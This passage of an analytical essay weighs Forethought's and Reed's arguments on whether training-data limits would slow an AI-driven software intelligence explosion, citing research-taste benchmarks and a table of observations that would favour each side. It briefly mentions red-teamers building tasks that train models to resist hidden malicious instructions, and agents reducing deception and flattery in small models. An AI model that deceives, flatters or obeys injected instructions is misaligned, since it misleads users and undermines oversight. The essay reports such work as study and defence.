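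Reed replies that nobody can choose the best learning method without trying it on a varied set of real problems. Forethought thinks digital problems are varied enough. But two of its examples, AlphaZero and Transformers, are algorithms that carried over to fields with plenty of data. AlphaZero moved from chess to Go with a perfect simulator and as many games as it needed, and Transformers learned images from huge image collections. Forethought needs an algorithm that also works with little data, and its only example of that is human learning, which evolved in the physical world rather than in a simulation.

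ARC-AGI-3 helps fill that gap, because Astra learned new games in fewer moves than most people. A similar result on work where feedback is slow and ambiguous would be much stronger evidence. Self-driving cars are a reason for caution. *Transformer* cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's point that developing these cars followed a path similar to AlphaZero's but took decades instead of hours, because safety limited how quickly developers could try each new version.

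An efficient learner would still need access to people's work. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Reed told *Transformer* that the process would be much slower in practice. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, recording would take months, the first attempt would fail, and learning how to use the new kind of data would take more time. Such obstacles could add several years.

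Companies may also refuse to share their data. Forethought expects AI developers to offer high prices, or to promise that a model trained on a firm's data will work only for that firm. In its example of how bargaining could still fail, three firms in an industry each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9, so at least one firm gets $3 or less. That firm would do better by holding out, because if only the other two sell, the industry earns $5 and the holdout gets $4 of it. Forethought still guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

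### How far practice carries over today

Forethought concedes that data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. If RL on one kind of task barely improves performance on others, developers may have to build data for most parts of a researcher's job, from designing experiments to running computing clusters.

Small experiments give mixed evidence on whether skills carry over to different tasks. EnvScaler's models learned about as much from applications unlike the test as from similar ones, and training on *Absolute Zero*'s coding puzzles made its model better at mathematics. But EnvScaler's training made a model worse at software repair, and most of SPADE's gain came on puzzles that resembled its training tasks. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, an essay prompted by the *AI 2027* forecast, reports no sign that RL in a narrow field is taking language models far beyond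 people, as it did for AlphaGo. Since then, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra has scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and helped solve long-standing open problems. Mathematics has moved closer to the AlphaGo pattern, but this is little evidence of how far mathematical skill carries over to other fields.

Reed sees AI companies' behaviour as a sign that skills learned through RL transfer poorly. If RL generalised well, he argues, the companies would have demonstrated it by now and wouldn't need so many tailored environments. *Transformer* puts their spending on outside data at billions of dollars a year, and cites guesses that making data takes about 20% of their compute. These figures are reasonable evidence that tailored data is worth having, but not that transfer is poor, because a company would still pay for legal tasks if training on coding gave its model only half of the legal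 skill it needed.

Spending also depends on finding experts. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading developers, told *Transformer* that human expertise is a severe bottleneck. His company needs specialists in prompt-based attacks to make tasks that train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. He said there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire", though he has a reason to stress the difficulty of work he sells.

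### Above the human-quality ceiling

Forethought's more serious worry is about quality. Its *human-quality ceiling* is roughly the best data that a developer can easily get from human experts or from things people have made. Past improvements have moved data towards this ceiling. Developers have filtered out bad web pages, and OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial spreadsheets as training examples. In each case, people already had the expertise or had already produced the good work, and the developer only had to collect it.

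Above the ceiling, AI has to make data better than anything people have produced. One way is to let a model think about a problem for a long time, then train it to reach the same answer quickly. Another is RL on tasks that are easier to check than to solve. People already build tasks that they can grade but can't solve, so progress can continue past the ceiling, but Forethought expects each improvement there to take more effort than extraction did.

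New techniques bring a second problem, which Forethought calls the "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs, as well as the original paper. When AI invents a replacement, there will be no such material about it. Models need many varied examples, so AI will have to write tutorials and practice material as well as a few papers. Until then, a system that matched human researchers on the old technique may fall behind them on the new one. This problem will disappear once models can learn a new idea as easily as people do.

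### Whether the handicap stays the same

Forethought argues that the data problem slows progress without stopping it from accelerating. In its example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and another month to reach superintelligence. If the data problem made each step take 50% longer, they would take six months and one and a half months, so the second would still be four times as fast as the first.

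The conclusion depends on the handicap being the same for both steps:

new ratio of step lengths = old ratio × (handicap on the second step ÷ handicap on the first)

In this example, the handicap would have to quadruple to cancel the acceleration, but Forethought chose the numbers for illustration. In the growth model with r at 1.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 0.79 times as long as the last, so a handicap that grew by 26% with each doubling would cancel the acceleration.

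Forethought expects the handicap to stay constant because neither step can draw on a stock of superhuman data. Both steps lack the same thing, but the handicap could still differ between them. It could grow because better work is harder to check, and because passing wrong answers does more damage on tasks that a model rarely solves. The useful tasks may also get longer, so each example would take more compute to produce while the supply of chips stays fixed. Or the handicap could shrink as models learn more from each example. Forethought adds that AI can eventually practise a new technique across thousands of copies at once, which no human researcher can do.

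The ceiling could also reduce r itself, if each doubling of effort brings a smaller gain than it used to. A constant handicap, such as every improvement taking 50% more effort, would leave r unchanged. Suppose r is 1.5 and data supplies 65% of the gains, the share in the September 2026 experiment on web text. If data gains above the ceiling are half as large for each doubling of effort, r falls to 1.5 × (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5), or about 1, and the acceleration disappears. Forethought accepts similar reasoning about algorithms that work only at large scale. It says that such algorithms might halve r and so block an explosion, but it counts that as a shortage of compute.

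Forethought also suggests that r could be higher than past trends imply once data passes the human-quality ceiling. Improving data may have become steadily harder as it approached human quality. If so, past trends already include that slowdown, which would stop getting worse beyond the ceiling. Forethought thinks this is less likely, because extracting data and making it from scratch seem to be different kinds of work. Overall, it would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion. This estimate rests on judgement and is the least secure part of the reply.

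### Judging research without a score

One reader of the essay suspected that progress couldn't accelerate much until AI learned from examples about as efficiently as people. Research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, has to change as a field does, and new fields offer few examples. Forethought thinks people would keep doing such parts of the work, or AI would make up for poor taste with speed and constant testing.

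*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured one part of this skill. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would pick the higher-scored proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, and almost every model was statistically close to guessing.

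With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. If those are a subset of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models put too much weight on how directly a proposal answers the question, and training might correct such a bias fairly easily. Doing well at other work doesn't guarantee good judgement here. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance.

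The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, because the researchers could discuss their scores and the models couldn't. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Useful training data for research judgement therefore takes a lot of work to produce, since even experts have to argue over their answers and discard the doubtful ones.

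Models do much better when experiments provide feedback. P-Zero Research's *TasteVal* (2026) gives people and models the same eight open-ended AI research problems and measures how much experimental compute they need to reach a given score. The best expert on each task needed an estimated 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) found that AI agents could reduce ten measurable faults in small models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from experienced researchers.

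*IdeaTaste* (2026) covers the earlier stage of choosing what to try. Six models read the research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the experimenters compared with the papers people published in 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. This comparison could penalise original ideas, so experts also reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them. The experts rated the AI proposals furthest below the human papers on expected success, and those that resembled no human paper did worst.

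AI can build training environments for running experiments, because each experiment produces a result to learn from. Choosing a research direction is harder to practise, since it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. But AI companies keep records of their own experiments, including the failures, and can run new ones to find out which proposals work, an advantage they lack in law or sales.

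### What would favour each side

Several observations could separate the two positions:

| Observation | Result that would favour Reed | Result that would favour Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained only on digital tasks takes up a new kind of work | It stays weak until it has a great deal of data from that work | It becomes skilled after about as much experience as a person needs |
| Developers rank learning methods on simulated tasks, then on real ones | The ranking changes | The ranking stays much the same |
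| The cost of expert data for each new skill | It stays level or rises | It falls as models improve |
| The gap between graders' scores and users' verdicts | It closes only with new data from users | It closes without such data |
| Gains from research once AI makes most of the training data | Each doubling of effort brings less than the one before | Gains slow once, and then the earlier pattern resumes |

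The last row bears on the equal handicap more than on Reed's premises, and nobody can observe it until AI makes most of the data. But some relevant experiments are possible now. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes isolating the role of data in software progress and randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers.

Ordinary product releases will be hard to interpret. If next year's models become much better at sales or management, Forethought could credit better learning methods, while Reed could credit training on customers' work. To tell which was right, outsiders would need to know how much of that work the developer had used.
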